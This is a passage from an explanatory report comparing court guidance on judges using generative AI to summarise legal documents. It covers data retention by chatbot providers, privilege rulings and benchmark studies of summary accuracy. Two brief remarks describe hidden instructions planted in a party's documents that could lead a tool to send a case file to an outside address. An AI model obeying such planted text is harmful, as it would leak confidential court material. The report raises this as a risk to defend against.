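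Shniger also asks what is left for a judge to summarise. Judges may not give the tool their notes on a pending case or confidential information, and they may not submit the parties' documents without first checking them for hidden instructions. The guidelines do not explain how to check. The courts concede part of his point in the grid, where they note that very little material connected with a judge's deliberations falls outside the protected categories. Published judgments do fall outside them, so a judge could have the tool describe the facts and the order in one.

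His description of the text as only prohibitions is too harsh, since the text lists five possible uses and works through the decision step by step. But it has no example. A sample instruction, with one acceptable and one unacceptable summary of the same testimony, would show judges where descriptive selection ends far better than the definition does. The regular training that the courts promise could provide these examples.

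The courts do not appear to have answered Shniger publicly. The closest thing to a defence is *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (Lee, 2026), published eight days before Shniger's criticism. Lee, a Canadian lawyer, sees the guidelines as protecting the rule of law. The Canadian constitution guarantees anyone charged with an offence a hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal, and Lee argues that a system with opaque reasoning should play no part in such a hearing. This is a strong argument against letting AI decide cases or write reasons, which Shniger also opposes. It applies less to a list of what a witness said, because a judge can check the list line by line without knowing how the model produced it.

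### New South Wales: no AI analysis of evidence

The New South Wales guidelines, at three pages, are shorter and blunter. In *Guidelines for New South Wales Judges*, dated 21 November 2024, Chief Justice Andrew Bell tells judges in all the state's courts not to use generative AI to formulate reasons for judgment, or for the "assessment or analysis of evidence" in preparation for them (Bell, 2024). He also bars judges from submitting any part of a draft judgment to an AI program, even for proofreading.

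The guidelines do not use the word "summary", so whether the ban covers one depends on what counts as analysis. A judge who asks for a summary of six affidavits to start writing the judgment is asking the tool to pick out what matters in the evidence, and the ban most naturally covers that. It probably does not cover a list of the affidavits with their dates and page numbers. A summary made for an early hearing about the timetable might also be permissible, because it is not used to prepare the judge's reasons. The guidelines do not settle these cases, and a cautious judge would treat anything more than an index as analysis.

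Judges may, however, use generative AI for "secondary legal research" on published law, which would include summarising a case report. They must then verify the result for accuracy, completeness, currency and suitability, and must not let it replace personal research by traditional methods. Checking for completeness is useful because it requires judges to look for omissions as well as mistakes. Checking for currency matters because even an accurate summary can still mislead if a higher court has since overturned the judgment.

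Under Bell's guidelines, judges should also require their associates, tipstaves (a judge's personal court attendants) and researchers to disclose any use of generative AI for research or related purposes. A judge who receives a case note from an associate will then at least know that a model may have written the first draft. The staff must also verify the output themselves.

Bell gives no reason for banning judges from using AI to analyse evidence. He warns about hallucinations, bias and incomplete data in research and other uses, where the remedy is to verify the output. But judges may not use AI to analyse evidence even if they check every line. This suggests that the ban, like Quebec's, rests more on a view of the judge's role than on how often the tools make mistakes. If so, better models would not be a reason to lift it.

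The guidelines were also out of date in naming Google Bard as an example of an AI program, since Google had renamed it Gemini nine months before Bell signed them. Bell expected them to need regular review. The practice note for lawyers allows them, within limits, to use AI to prepare chronologies and summarise documents and transcripts. A barrister in Sydney may therefore use AI to summarise a transcript, though the judge may not do so on the stricter reading of the guidelines.

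The Commission de révision agricole du Canada, a small tribunal that reviews penalties under farming and food safety laws, takes a similar approach to evidence. Its members may not ask AI, or anyone else, to analyse the evidence or write their reasons. The tribunal permits AI for editing and translating its decisions, a use that Quebec and New South Wales exclude for drafts. It does not give members permission to summarise anything with AI, including published law.

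### The guidance compared

The English guidance is in the first row for comparison.

| Body | Date | Summaries of published law | Summaries of submissions and evidence | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, England and Wales | October 2025 | Allowed | Allowed | Check accuracy; judges read the underlying documents |
| New Zealand courts | December 2023 | Allowed | No separate rule | Check accuracy |
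| Hong Kong Judiciary | July 2024 | Allowed | No separate rule | Check accuracy; legal analysis not recommended |
| Canadian Judicial Council, first edition | September 2024 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No delegation of decisions; verify as far as possible |
| New South Wales courts | November 2024 | Allowed as secondary research | Barred where it amounts to analysis for a judgment | Verify, including for completeness; staff tell the judge |
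| US federal judiciary | July 2025 | General permission to use AI | General permission to use AI | No delegation of core functions; verify independently |
| Federal Court of Canada | September 2025 | Research allowed | Processing large volumes of information allowed | Human verification |
| Supreme Court of Victoria | May 2026 | No separate rule | Allowed, including chronologies | No substitute for reading or hearing evidence and submissions |
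| Quebec's four courts | August 2026 | Descriptive only | Descriptive only, and little material qualifies | Full check against the source; no confidential or identifiable data |
| Canadian Judicial Council, second edition | October 2026 | Depends on the use | Depends on the use | Use sorted as appropriate, high-risk or inappropriate |

Victoria and the Canadian Judicial Council became more open in 2026, but Quebec adopted one of the strictest texts in the table that same year, so guidance has not moved steadily towards permission. Access to tools explains part of the difference. The English judiciary was writing for judges who had a secured assistant on their devices, while Quebec's courts were writing for judges who had only commercial products.

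### International principles and the EU AI Act

International bodies have mostly not gone into this much detail. UNESCO's 2025 guidelines for courts and tribunals set out fifteen principles, including human oversight, information security and accountability, for judiciaries to turn into their own rules. A judge deciding whether to use AI to summarise a witness statement can draw on these principles but won't find a specific answer in them.

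The Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice also prepared guidelines on generative AI in 2025. Its draft has headings on transparent reasoning, proportionality and caution in deployment, procedural fairness, and the state's responsibility for damage caused by the use of generative AI. National guidance on summaries contains little about the state's responsibility because it concentrates on the judge's personal responsibility. If a court gives its judges a tool that regularly drops one side's evidence from summaries, it seems unfair to hold only the judges to account.

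The EU AI Act, which is binding law rather than guidance, classes as high-risk any AI system intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to facts. This would probably cover a tool built to summarise evidence for a decision. The Act exempts some narrow procedural and preparatory tasks, and its preamble excludes purely administrative work such as anonymising judgments. The EU has postponed the start of the duties for this category from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

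## What case material may be put into an AI tool?

In England and Wales, what a judge may enter into an AI tool depends on whether the text is already public and which tool the judge uses. Judges must not enter anything into a public AI tool that is not already in the public domain, and the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary tells them to regard whatever they type there as "published to all the world". They may therefore enter a published judgment into such a tool, but not most of a case file.

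The guidance also advises judges to use work devices for AI rather than their own, and to refuse if an AI app on a phone asks for access to other information on the phone. They should report any accidental leak, and a leak that includes personal data counts as a data incident.

The judiciary justifies the rule by saying that public chatbots "remember every question that you ask them" and that the information is then available for answering other users. Anyone can check this claim against the providers' published terms.

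### What happens to the text

If a judge pastes a medical report into a personal ChatGPT account and asks for a summary, the chat stays in the account's history until the judge deletes it. OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, stores such content on its own and its contractors' systems, in the US and elsewhere. Some of its staff and contractors may read it to investigate abuse, provide support, deal with legal matters or, unless the user opts out, improve the models.

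OpenAI may also train later models on the report. Training adjusts a model's numerical settings so that it predicts text better, and the model does not normally keep a copy of each document. Models sometimes repeat a passage word for word, but mostly one that occurs many times in the training data. A report that one judge pasted once is unlikely to reappear, though nobody can rule it out.

Case material entered into ChatGPT is more likely to resurface in the judge's own account than in another user's. ChatGPT's memory feature can carry details from one chat into later ones, so a detail from one family's case could turn up in a summary of another's.

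Accidents and court orders are further risks. In March 2023 a bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's chats. In 2025 a US court hearing the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep chats that users had deleted.

The table sets out the main terms for personal accounts in 2026, from OpenAI's help pages and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

| | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Gemini (Google) |
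|---|---|---|
| Training on the user's text | Yes, unless the user opts out; the opt-out covers new chats only | Yes, while the "Keep Activity" setting is on |
| Ordinary storage | Until the user deletes the chat | 18 months, unless the user changes the period |
| After the user deletes a chat | Up to 30 days, or longer for security or legal reasons | Up to three years for chats that human reviewers have seen |
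| Most private setting | Temporary chat: no training, but possibly a copy for 30 days | Temporary chat, or Keep Activity off: no training, storage for 72 hours |
| Giving feedback on an answer | May release the whole chat for training | May release the last 24 hours of chats, including uploads |

### Do chatbots remember every question?

"Remember" is a fair word for an ordinary chat, because both companies store chats by default. The claim about other users is harder to defend, because neither company describes its chatbot looking up one person's chat to answer someone else. Text could pass from one user to another through training, but a user can prevent that. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* confirms that data sharing is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans, and explains how to switch it off.

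According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a user who clicks thumbs up or thumbs down may release the entire conversation for training, even after opting out. A judge who enters a medical report and clicks thumbs up on the summary might therefore release the report as well.

The judiciary's advice to disable chat history is also out of date. It says this should prevent training and lead to conversations being permanently deleted after 30 days. That described ChatGPT well in 2023, when one switch controlled both history and training. OpenAI now has separate controls, so a judge who clears the history has not opted out of training. The nearest equivalent is a temporary chat, but OpenAI's *Temporary chat FAQ* says the company may still keep a copy for up to 30 days. In Gemini, one setting still controls both, but even when it is off, Google may use human reviewers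 to protect its users and the public.

Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers. This protects the judge, but not a patient named in a report the judge entered.

The rule is sound, although part of the explanation is wrong. The judiciary tells judges to assume that anything they enter is disclosed, even with chat history off, and both companies ask users not to enter confidential or sensitive information that they would not want anyone to review. A better explanation would be that the provider may keep the text, its staff may read it, and the court has no contract to prevent either. A judge who believes the danger is that the tool will use the text to answer other users' questions could find the opt-out switch and conclude that the danger has gone.

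### What a secured tool changes

According to Rose, the tools that the Position Statement allows judges to use must have UK data residency, enterprise data protection and disabled web access.

UK data residency means the provider stores the data in the United Kingdom. This avoids much of the difficulty of sending personal data abroad, but American authorities can still demand the data in some cases. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, they can require American companies such as Microsoft to hand over data the companies control in other countries.

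Under its business terms, which it calls enterprise data protection, Microsoft handles a customer's text on the customer's instructions and does not train its underlying models on it. Of the three conditions, this one deals most directly with the risks of a public tool.

A chatbot that searches the internet sends out search terms, and terms drawn from a case file might include a party's name. Turning off web access prevents this. It also makes it harder for hidden instructions in a party's document to send the file to an outside address, and it keeps newspaper reports out of a summary of the evidence. But the tool then can't look up judgments online.

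When the judiciary announced Copilot Chat in April 2025, it said that judges' data "remains secure and private" as long as they are logged into their eJudiciary accounts (Local Government Lawyer, *Courts and Tribunals Judiciary issues refreshed guidance on use of AI*). A judge who opens Copilot through a personal account may therefore not have this protection, even on the same laptop. The law firm Goodwin (2026) notes that many providers have public and enterprise versions of the same tool, with data terms that may differ significantly. OpenAI, for example, does not train on content from its business products by default.

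By April 2026 judges had two secure systems, according to Birss's speech *Legal professional privilege in the Age of AI* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026). One is a secure form of Copilot, available to every judge in England and Wales, and the other is a tool that HMCTS and the Ministry of Justice developed in-house.

The October 2025 guidance implies that judges may enter confidential material into secure AI tools, though it does not expressly allow this. It bans such material from public chatbots and tells judges to make sure that any tool they use is secure. Birss's own habits confirm this reading. When he has finished writing a judgment, which is about as confidential as anything in a court until the parties see it, he gives it to Copilot and asks for any internal inconsistencies, then decides which suggestions to accept.

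Some risks remain even in a secured tool. Its administrators may have access to what judges enter. The version of Copilot for leadership judges can search their emails and files, which makes a badly filed document easier to find. The summary is also a new copy of confidential information, which the judge has to store and delete as carefully as the original. The judiciary's pilots tested the handling of sensitive material, but Rose does not report the results.

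### The duties behind the rule

Several legal duties lie behind the confidentiality rule, and they protect different documents.

Data protection law covers information about identifiable living people, with stricter conditions for information on subjects such as health. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, does not supervise judges when they act in a judicial capacity. This is probably why, under the guidance, a judge who leaks personal data should contact the Judicial Office. A solicitor who makes the same mistake may have to deal with the regulator.

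An anonymity order forbids people to identify someone involved in a case. Removing the name is often not enough, because readers can still identify the person by combining other details, which lawyers call jigsaw identification. For example, a neighbour may recognise a child from their age, rare illness and father's job. Birss described judges who use AI to help anonymise their judgments, and who found that it picked out such risky combinations as well as obvious names.

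The Administration of Justice Act 1960 adds a restriction for children's cases. Publishing information about a private hearing that concerns a child can be contempt of court, and judges have interpreted "publication" to include some private communications. Sending a report from such a case to a chatbot's provider could arguably count as publication.

Disclosure creates a different duty, which binds the parties but not the judge. In a civil case, each side may have to hand over relevant documents, including ones that damage its own case. In return, rule 31.22 of the Civil Procedure Rules lets the recipient use them only for that case. The restriction ends if the court reads the document, or someone refers to it, at a public hearing, unless the court orders it to continue. It also ends if the court gives permission, or if the disclosing party and the document's owner both agree.

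### The Upper Tribunal on open and closed tools

Legal professional privilege lets clients keep confidential exchanges with their lawyers secret, even from a court. Judges seldom see privileged documents because parties may withhold them, though a judge may read one to decide a disputed claim to privilege. Lawyers handle privileged documents every day, and the main English decision on privilege and AI tools arose partly from a lawyer using ChatGPT to make summaries.

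The Upper Tribunal's *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026 UKUT 81 (IAC)) dealt with two immigration firms that had cited non-existent cases. ("UK" stands for an appellant whose name the tribunal withheld.) One firm denied using ChatGPT to draft its arguments and said it used AI only occasionally, for administrative tasks such as summarising decision letters. At the hearing, its adviser said he had uploaded Home Office decision letters to ChatGPT to summarise them for clients, and had pasted in draft emails to clients. By then he accepted that this was a data breach.

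The three judges wrote that putting such letters into "an open source AI tool, such as ChatGPT" places the information on the internet in the public domain, breaches client confidentiality and waives privilege. They said closed source tools "such as Microsoft Copilot" are available for tasks such as summarising "without these risks". In their general conclusions, they added that the conduct might justify referring a lawyer to the professional regulator, and that the Information Commissioner's Office should be told in any event.

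The practical advice is good, but the reasoning has several weaknesses. "Open source" normally describes software whose code anyone may inspect and run. ChatGPT is not open source, and a court could run an open-source model on its own computer without sending text to anyone. The judges evidently meant to distinguish public tools from secured ones. *AI in employment disputes*, by the law firm Tughans, also questions the terms. Copilot is an awkward example too, because Microsoft offers it to the general public as well as to organisations.

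OpenAI also does not publish chats on the internet, although it stores them and may let its staff read them or use them for training. The remark about privilege fits the emails better than the decision letters. A letter from the Home Office comes from the client's opponent, so it is not a confidential exchange between client and lawyer, even if its contents are private.

The hardest question is whether giving a privileged document to a provider waives the privilege. In *Gotha City v Sotheby's* (1998), the Court of Appeal accepted that under English law a client can show legal advice to a third party in confidence and still assert privilege against everyone else. OpenAI's staff and contractors are bound by confidentiality obligations, which helps the client's argument. But the company may also use the text for its own purposes, which is hard to reconcile with receiving it in confidence. A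 personal account with training switched off falls somewhere in between, and the judges did not consider that case.

The tribunal was not asked to decide whether any particular material had lost its privilege, as the law firm Osborne Clarke points out, and its comments on the subject are brief. The comments will carry weight because, according to another firm, DAC Beachcroft, this was the first English court or tribunal to address the issue directly. However, a later court could take a different view after hearing full argument. The tribunal issued the decision to the parties in November 2025 and published it on 19 February 2026, according to the Law Gazette.

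In a speech two months later, Birss quoted the tribunal's conclusion and noted that privilege has always required confidentiality, so on the current approach it would not seem to attach to exchanges with a public AI system. But he added that there may be "more to be said about the precise factual position" of text in these systems, though "on any view one cannot assume that confidentiality is preserved". His position is more careful than the tribunal's, and better, because it gives lawyers the same advice without depending on the claim that ChatGPT publishes what people type.

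He also considered a lawyer who uses a secured system to help advise a client. He found it hard to see how this could affect the client's privilege, since lawyers have always been free to consult textbooks. The comparison is slightly imperfect because a textbook does not receive the client's documents, but the difference should matter little if a contract keeps them confidential.

A person who asks a chatbot for legal advice without a lawyer has a weaker claim to privilege. Birss typed a question about a broken window into ChatGPT and got an answer much like a solicitor's first reply to a new client. But in 2013 the UK Supreme Court refused to extend privilege to legal advice from accountants, and anyone claiming it for a chatbot's advice would have to address the court's reasons. In February 2026 a federal court in New York ruled against Bradley Heppner, a fraud defendant who wanted to protect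 his exchanges with Claude. Speakers cited the case to warn Irish solicitors, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Legal professional privilege AI risk, solicitors told* (2026). A Canadian court might not agree. Canada's protection for documents prepared for litigation is broader than New York's, according to JD Supra's *AI and Legal Privilege*.

### Stricter rules elsewhere

California's rule for court staff, like England's, distinguishes between public and secured tools. Quebec's courts have no secured tool and exclude all confidential and identifiable data from AI tools.

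Chief Justice Bell's *Guidelines for New South Wales Judges* depend more on the type of document. Their ban on submitting draft judgments covers Copilot and products designed for lawyers, even under a secure contract. Birss's habit of checking his finished judgments with Copilot would break this rule. The two judiciaries share a legal tradition and a worry about leaks. The most likely explanation for their difference is that the English judiciary trusts its contract with Microsoft, while Bell, writing in 2024, had no comparable tool in mind.

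Bell's text is less direct than the English guidance about other confidential material. He lists weak safeguards among the shortcomings of public chatbots that judges should know about, but does not separately ban entering private information. He describes the technology a little more accurately, though, warning that a chatbot "may, unless disabled" remember prompts and use them to answer others.

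The state's practice note for parties is more precise than either text for judges. It covers documents that an opponent had to produce, subpoenaed material and anything subject to a suppression order. Nobody may enter these into a generative AI program unless the lawyer or person running the case is satisfied that the text will stay in a controlled environment where the supplier owes a duty of confidentiality, that it will be used only for that case, and that no one will train a model on it. English judges could usefully ask the same questions about their own tools.

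### Three documents, one judge

A hypothetical circuit judge in England who hears family and civil cases wants summaries of a published Court of Appeal judgment, a psychologist's report on a seven-year-old, and a supplier's internal pricing memo.

The judgment is the easiest item to deal with. The Position Statement limits the judge to approved tools, so she should use Copilot through her judicial account. She should attach the full text, since the tool cannot search for it. If she used a public tool, she would also have to be careful about what she typed alongside the judgment, because "Summarise this for my case about the Leeds surgeon" would tell the provider something that is not public. She should also check that the judgment is still online, because courts occasionally withdraw one that has identified somebody by mistake.

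The psychologist's report must not go into a public AI tool because it comes from a private hearing, contains health information about a child, and is subject to an anonymity order. Changing the child's name would not change this, because she could still be identified from what the report says about her school, her brother's disability and her mother's arrest.

The guidance does not stop the judge from giving the report to a secured tool, provided that she checks the summary and reads the report herself. It is less clear whether the judiciary has approved this use. Scottish Legal News reports that the judiciary's testing has focused initially on lower-risk applications, and summarising a child's psychological assessment does not seem to be one, so she should ask first. In New South Wales, Bell's ban on analysing evidence would probably prevent her from using the tool this way while preparing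 her judgment, and in Quebec the identifiable data would rule it out.

If she pastes the report into ChatGPT by mistake, she should delete the chat, tell her leadership judge and the Judicial Office, and report a data incident. Deleting the chat limits the damage, but it can't undo any training or human review that has already happened.

When a supplier has to disclose a pricing memo to a customer who is suing it, the memo is not public before the trial, so the judge may put it only into a secured tool. The customer's lawyers should do the same, because a provider that trained its models on the memo would be using it for something other than the case. Rule 31.22 has no conditions about AI, so the lawyers have to infer this from its general wording.

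At the trial, a barrister reads three paragraphs of the twelve-page memo aloud. Unless the court orders otherwise, this ends the restriction on the customer's use of the document, but it does not put the whole memo in the public domain. A reporter in the courtroom has heard only those three paragraphs, and an outsider who wants the rest may need the court's permission. The judge should therefore keep using the secured tool.

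She needs to take more care if the memo is in a confidentiality ring, meaning the court has ordered that only named people may see it. The order would normally list lawyers and experts, and whoever drafted it may not have thought about the administrators of the judge's AI system. Before she asks for a summary, she should find out who else could open the memo.

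## How accurate are AI summaries of legal material?

AI summaries of legal documents now contain few invented facts when the tool has the full text, but they often omit important information. In a 2026 test on long American case files, the best model's summaries covered only about 55% of the information that legal experts had included in theirs. Results are better on shorter documents, and in one comparison every AI tool outscored the lawyers. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing the scoring method, because some methods barely penalize omissions.

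### Ways of scoring a summary

The oldest method counts how many words an AI summary shares with one that a person wrote. Farzi, Dietz and Lewis explain in *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) that such scores miss paraphrases and measure factual accuracy poorly. If a lawyer's summary reads "The court dismissed the appeal", an AI summary that reads "The court allowed the appeal" gets the outcome wrong but scores 80% on the simplest version of the measure, because it shares four of the five words. "The appellant lost" is correct but scores 20%, because it shares only "the".

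Expert marking is slower but fairer, though experts can disagree. In *Advantages of Domain Knowledge Injection for Legal Document Summarization* (2026), a law expert marked AI summaries of Indian judgments from 1 to 5 on how much important information they kept and how well they agreed with the judgment. The expert also rated how well each summary covered the ratio and the ruling, which is sensible because a summary can describe the facts at length and hardly mention the outcome. In *Summarisation of German Judgments in conjunction with a Class-based Evaluation* (2025), reviewers of AI summaries of judgments from Germany's Federal Court of Justice differed considerably on some criteria.

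The most informative method splits a summary into separate statements and checks them against the source, or against a list of points that a good summary should contain. It measures precision, the share of the summary's statements that are correct, and recall, the share of the expected points that the summary includes. Invented statements lower precision, and omissions lower recall.

Farzi and colleagues built a checking tool along these lines for depositions, the transcripts of sworn evidence that witnesses give before an American trial. One AI summary put the value of a life insurance policy at $10 million. The transcript contains the figure but does not connect it with life insurance, so the tool flagged the citation as insufficient. Searching the transcript for "$10 million" would not have revealed the error.

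A summary can score well on precision and recall and still leave out something important. Suppose five judges decide an appeal, and testers list 20 points that a summary should contain. The summary includes 18 of them and makes no mistakes, so its precision is 100% and its recall is 90%. It omits that two of the judges dissented and that the ruling covers only contracts signed before 2020. A judge who relied on the summary would think the decision was unanimous and might apply it to a contract from 2023. The score gives those two points the same weight as the date of the hearing. Testers can give important points more weight, but choosing the weights takes much the same legal skill as writing the summary.

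### Judgments

Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgments to Issues*, used DeepSeek V3, a cheap Chinese model, to identify the legal issues in Italian tax judgments and summarise each one. Two specialists with doctorates in tax law checked the results for 50 judgments, listing the issues themselves before seeing the model's list. They rejected four of the model's 78 issues (5%) because these were not in the judgments. The model found only 70% of the issues one specialist listed and 82% of those the other listed.

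Part of that gap comes from instructing the model that a judgment typically has one or two main issues. Ordinary disagreement between specialists also contributes. On the 20 judgments that both specialists read, one counted 47 issues and the other 37.

The specialists also marked the model's summaries out of 5, and the averages were 4.74 for correctness and 4.85 for completeness. Those marks cover only the issues that the model found. If a court decides first that a claim is in time and then that it fails, the model can miss the first issue and still get full marks for completeness on its summary of the second.

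Invented references were more common than invented issues. Of the 264 legal references the model listed, 31 (12%) were spurious. Twenty of these were supposed legal principles that the model either added itself or made out of ordinary concepts in the judgment. Under 5% of the references to legislation, cases and official guidance were spurious. A conventional program that searched the judgment for each reference caught 29 of the 31, but it also removed seven genuine references.

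That kind of search cannot catch a wrong account of why the judge cited something. The model also gave reasons for the main citations, and about a fifth of those reasons did not match how the judge had used them. This error is more dangerous for a judge reading the summary, because the case is real and is named in the judgment.

*TriBench-Ko* (2026) suggests that newer models have improved much more at spotting inventions than at spotting omissions. Researchers at Seoul National University and the telecoms company KT gave 13 models Korean legal texts with prepared statements, such as a candidate summary of a judgment, and asked whether each statement was correct. Some false statements included invented material, and others left out something legally essential. Three Korean lawyers reviewed the answers.

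On a scale where 1 is perfect, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.84 at detecting inventions and 0.49 at detecting omissions. The newer GPT-5.4 scored 0.93 and 0.53. Random guessing would score about 0.5 if true and false statements were equally common, so even the newer model was barely better than chance at detecting omissions.

The test probably makes current models look worse than they are. The researchers limited each answer to 64 tokens, which leaves almost no room for the reasoning that many models now write before they answer. The scores also cover other tasks, including choosing relevant precedents, where omissions were hardest to spot. The models were also judging summaries rather than writing them.

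The result still matters to a judge who plans to check one AI summary with another AI tool. One of the Korean texts was a Supreme Court decision that a mortgage contract was void because a party lacked the capacity to make it. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, accepted a summary that gave this outcome but left out the evidence about capacity and the court's rejection of the lower court's reasoning.

AI tools are much better at checking what a summary does contain. In *When Citations Mislead* (2026), testers gave models the full text of a court opinion and a short claim about it, often worded to mislead. All but one model judged more than 90% of the claims correctly. The models were better at spotting claims that the opinion contradicted than claims about points it never addressed. The safest model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrongly accepted about 3.5% of the unsupported claims.

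### Long case files

*Gavel* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) is the most thorough test of AI summaries of long case files. It uses 100 American civil rights lawsuits, most of them filed in 2025, from a public website where legal experts spend one to four hours summarising each case. Twelve models summarised the same files, which ranged from about 32,000 to 512,000 tokens, or very roughly 25,000 to 400,000 words. An AI grader compared each summary with the expert's on 26 kinds of information, such as the parties, the rulings and any settlement.

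Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with a precision of 67% and a recall of 55%, even though its instructions included the list of 26 items. The grader compared the AI summary with the expert's summary, not with the case file, so a true detail that the expert had left out counted as a mistake. The precision figure therefore does not mean that a third of the summary was invented.

Performance varied widely with the type of fact. On a scale from 0 to 1, Gemini scored 0.97 for the filing date and 0.80 for the judge's name, but at most 0.12 on each of the three settlement items. Only eight of the 100 cases had settlement terms, so the settlement scores rest on few examples. One plausible explanation for the gap is that a party's name recurs throughout a file, while a settlement usually appears once, near the end. A judge may care most about this kind of fact, such as an agreement that disposed of half the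 claim.

Summaries of longer files were also worse. Gemini's score fell by about a tenth between the shortest and longest files, even though the longest files fit within its input limit. Some omissions occur because the summaries are short. On the longest files, most of the leading models wrote 500 to 800 words, while the experts wrote about 1,200. A judge can ask for a longer summary.

Changing how the tool reads the file made a bigger difference than changing the model. When models read each file in pieces and updated a list of the 26 items as they went, recall was on average 28 points higher than in the summaries of the five best models. However, mistakes from early pieces tended to stay on the list. A court choosing a tool should therefore ask the supplier how it handles a 2,000-page file, as well as which model it uses.

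The exact percentages are less certain than they look. When Dou and colleagues compared possible AI graders with human readers, the best scored only 72 out of 100 at identifying which listed items a summary contained. All the models they ranked are from 2025 or earlier, and the stronger models released since would probably omit less.

### Are lawyers' summaries better?

In 2024, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, the country's corporate regulator, compared summaries by ten of its staff with those of Llama 2, a model Meta released in 2023. Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance* reports that reviewers marked the summaries without knowing that any came from AI. The staff scored 61 out of 75 (81%) and the model 35 (47%), according to Riotact (2024), a Canberra news site. The regulator stressed that it had tested one model at one point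 in time.

Average accuracy scores can hide very inaccurate summaries. In an undated trial at the law firm Ashurst, experts scored lawyers' first drafts of case summaries between 3 and 4 out of 5 for accuracy, and AI drafts between 1 and 4.

By February 2025 the comparison had reversed. Vals AI's *Vals Legal AI Report* compared four legal AI products with lawyers. An outside firm recruited the lawyers, who did not know they were part of a test. Large American law firms supplied the tasks and the points that a good answer should contain. The summarising task had 20 documents and 197 such points, and the score is the percentage of those points that the answers included.

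| Task | Lawyers | CoCounsel | Harvey | Oliver | Vincent AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising documents | 50.3% | 77.2% | 72.1% | 62.4% | 58.9% |
| Answering questions about transcripts | 53.7% | Did not enter | 77.8% | Did not enter | 64.8% |
| Building chronologies | 80.2% | 78.0% | 80.2% | 66.9% | Withdrew |

The tools were also much faster. On the tasks that all four attempted, the lawyers averaged nearly 39 minutes per answer, compared with six minutes for the slowest tool and 29 seconds for the fastest.

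The lawyers' 50% score is a poor guide to how well a judge's own assistant would do, because the lawyers knew nothing about the reader or the purpose of the summary. They also wrote tersely, which lowers a score based on the number of expected points included. The scoring also seems to have no penalty for invented facts, since it only checks for the expected points. An AI model did the marking, and people rechecked only the answers it had failed. Suppliers could withdraw before publication, and LexisNexis did. Still, the lawyers left out half of what the law firms wanted, which supports the English judiciary's comparison of AI summaries with human ones.

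One question asked for a one-paragraph summary of the filing requirements in a new American rule on money laundering, which was more than 100 pages long. Most of the tools omitted the $5,000 threshold at which investment advisers must report a suspicious transaction. Without it, the summary reads as if advisers must report every suspicious transaction, yet an answer with this omission still scored 75%.

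The other question was how many lawyers represented Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, when she gave evidence in 2017. Page 2 of the transcript lists three lawyers for her. On page 14, two of the company's lawyers add that they also represent her as its chief executive. The expected answer was five, and only Vincent AI gave it. Corrections like this are common in witness evidence, and anyone could easily miss one that comes twelve pages later.

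### The Home Office's asylum summaries

The best British figures come from asylum decisions, not courts. In 2024 the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, tried a tool that summarises transcripts of asylum interviews, which can run to 50 pages or more. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), technical specialists checked every summary before a caseworker saw it and removed 9% for being inaccurate or missing information. The Home Office does not give separate figures for the two faults.

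Caseworkers with a summary took 23 minutes less on average to review transcripts than a comparison group. This 32% reduction implies that the review normally took about 72 minutes. Caseworkers logged the data themselves, for 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. The figures exclude the time the specialists spent checking. Some caseworkers gained little because the summaries did not show where in the transcript each point came from, so they had to look for it.

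The Home Office also reports that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. This figure appears to come from a survey of 26 respondents, in which case it represents six people. A check on a sample of decisions found similar quality with and without the tool. That is only mildly reassuring, because the specialists had already removed the summaries most likely to cause a bad decision.

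*AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing critical of the tools, reports that the department put the summariser into full use in April 2026. The summariser uses GPT-4o, and caseworkers do not have to check its output against the transcript. When an MP asked about error rates that month, the minister, Norris, gave the pilot's figures of 9% and 23% and said the department had not yet rolled the tool out (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*).

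If the error rate is still 9% and specialists no longer screen the summaries, about one in eleven summaries that caseworkers open will be faulty. According to Alsherif and Deen, applicants cannot see or correct the summaries of their own interviews, so the people most likely to notice a missing fact cannot point it out. The pilot was too small to test fully whether some groups of applicants fare worse, and the Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) notes that no UK study of the justice system has measured how AI-assisted processes affect individuals or how the effects differ between groups.

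### What does a 1% error rate mean?

Suppose an AI summary of a case file states 200 facts, and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The 1% is an assumption for illustration. The summary would contain two errors on average (200 × 0.01). The chance that it contains no errors would be about 13% (0.99^200), so the chance of at least one would be about 87%.

Errors cluster, contrary to the assumption of independence. If the tool misreads a badly scanned witness statement, many of the facts it takes from that statement may be wrong. In an extreme case, the 200 facts come from ten documents, 20 from each, and the tool has a 1% chance of getting every fact from a document wrong and otherwise gets them all right. The expected number of errors is still two, but the chance of at least one falls to about 10%, and any summary with errors has at least 20.

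A judge who checks 20 of the 200 facts at random has a 19% chance of finding at least one error if two scattered facts are wrong, and an 89% chance if all 20 facts from a misread document are wrong. A random sample is therefore more likely to expose a misread document than an isolated slip. A judge who finds one error should check everything else that came from the same document.

A single error rate also treats all facts as equally difficult, which the results for filing dates and settlements contradict.

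This calculation does not include omissions, because it counts only the facts that the summary states. If the tool left out 150 of the 200 facts, the summary would look more accurate, because the expected number of errors would fall to 0.5 and the chance of at least one to about 39%.

A judge can find some omissions in an AI summary without redoing the work, although *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes redoing it as the only way. The judge can look for things that often go missing, such as dissents, costs orders and conditions on a ruling. Running the tool twice can also help, because Piccioli and colleagues found that their model gave different results on identical judgments, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. Comparing two summaries will reveal a point that only one includes, but not a point that both omit. Rare facts near the end of a long file are the most likely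 to be missing from both.

### How well do the guidance's warnings fit?

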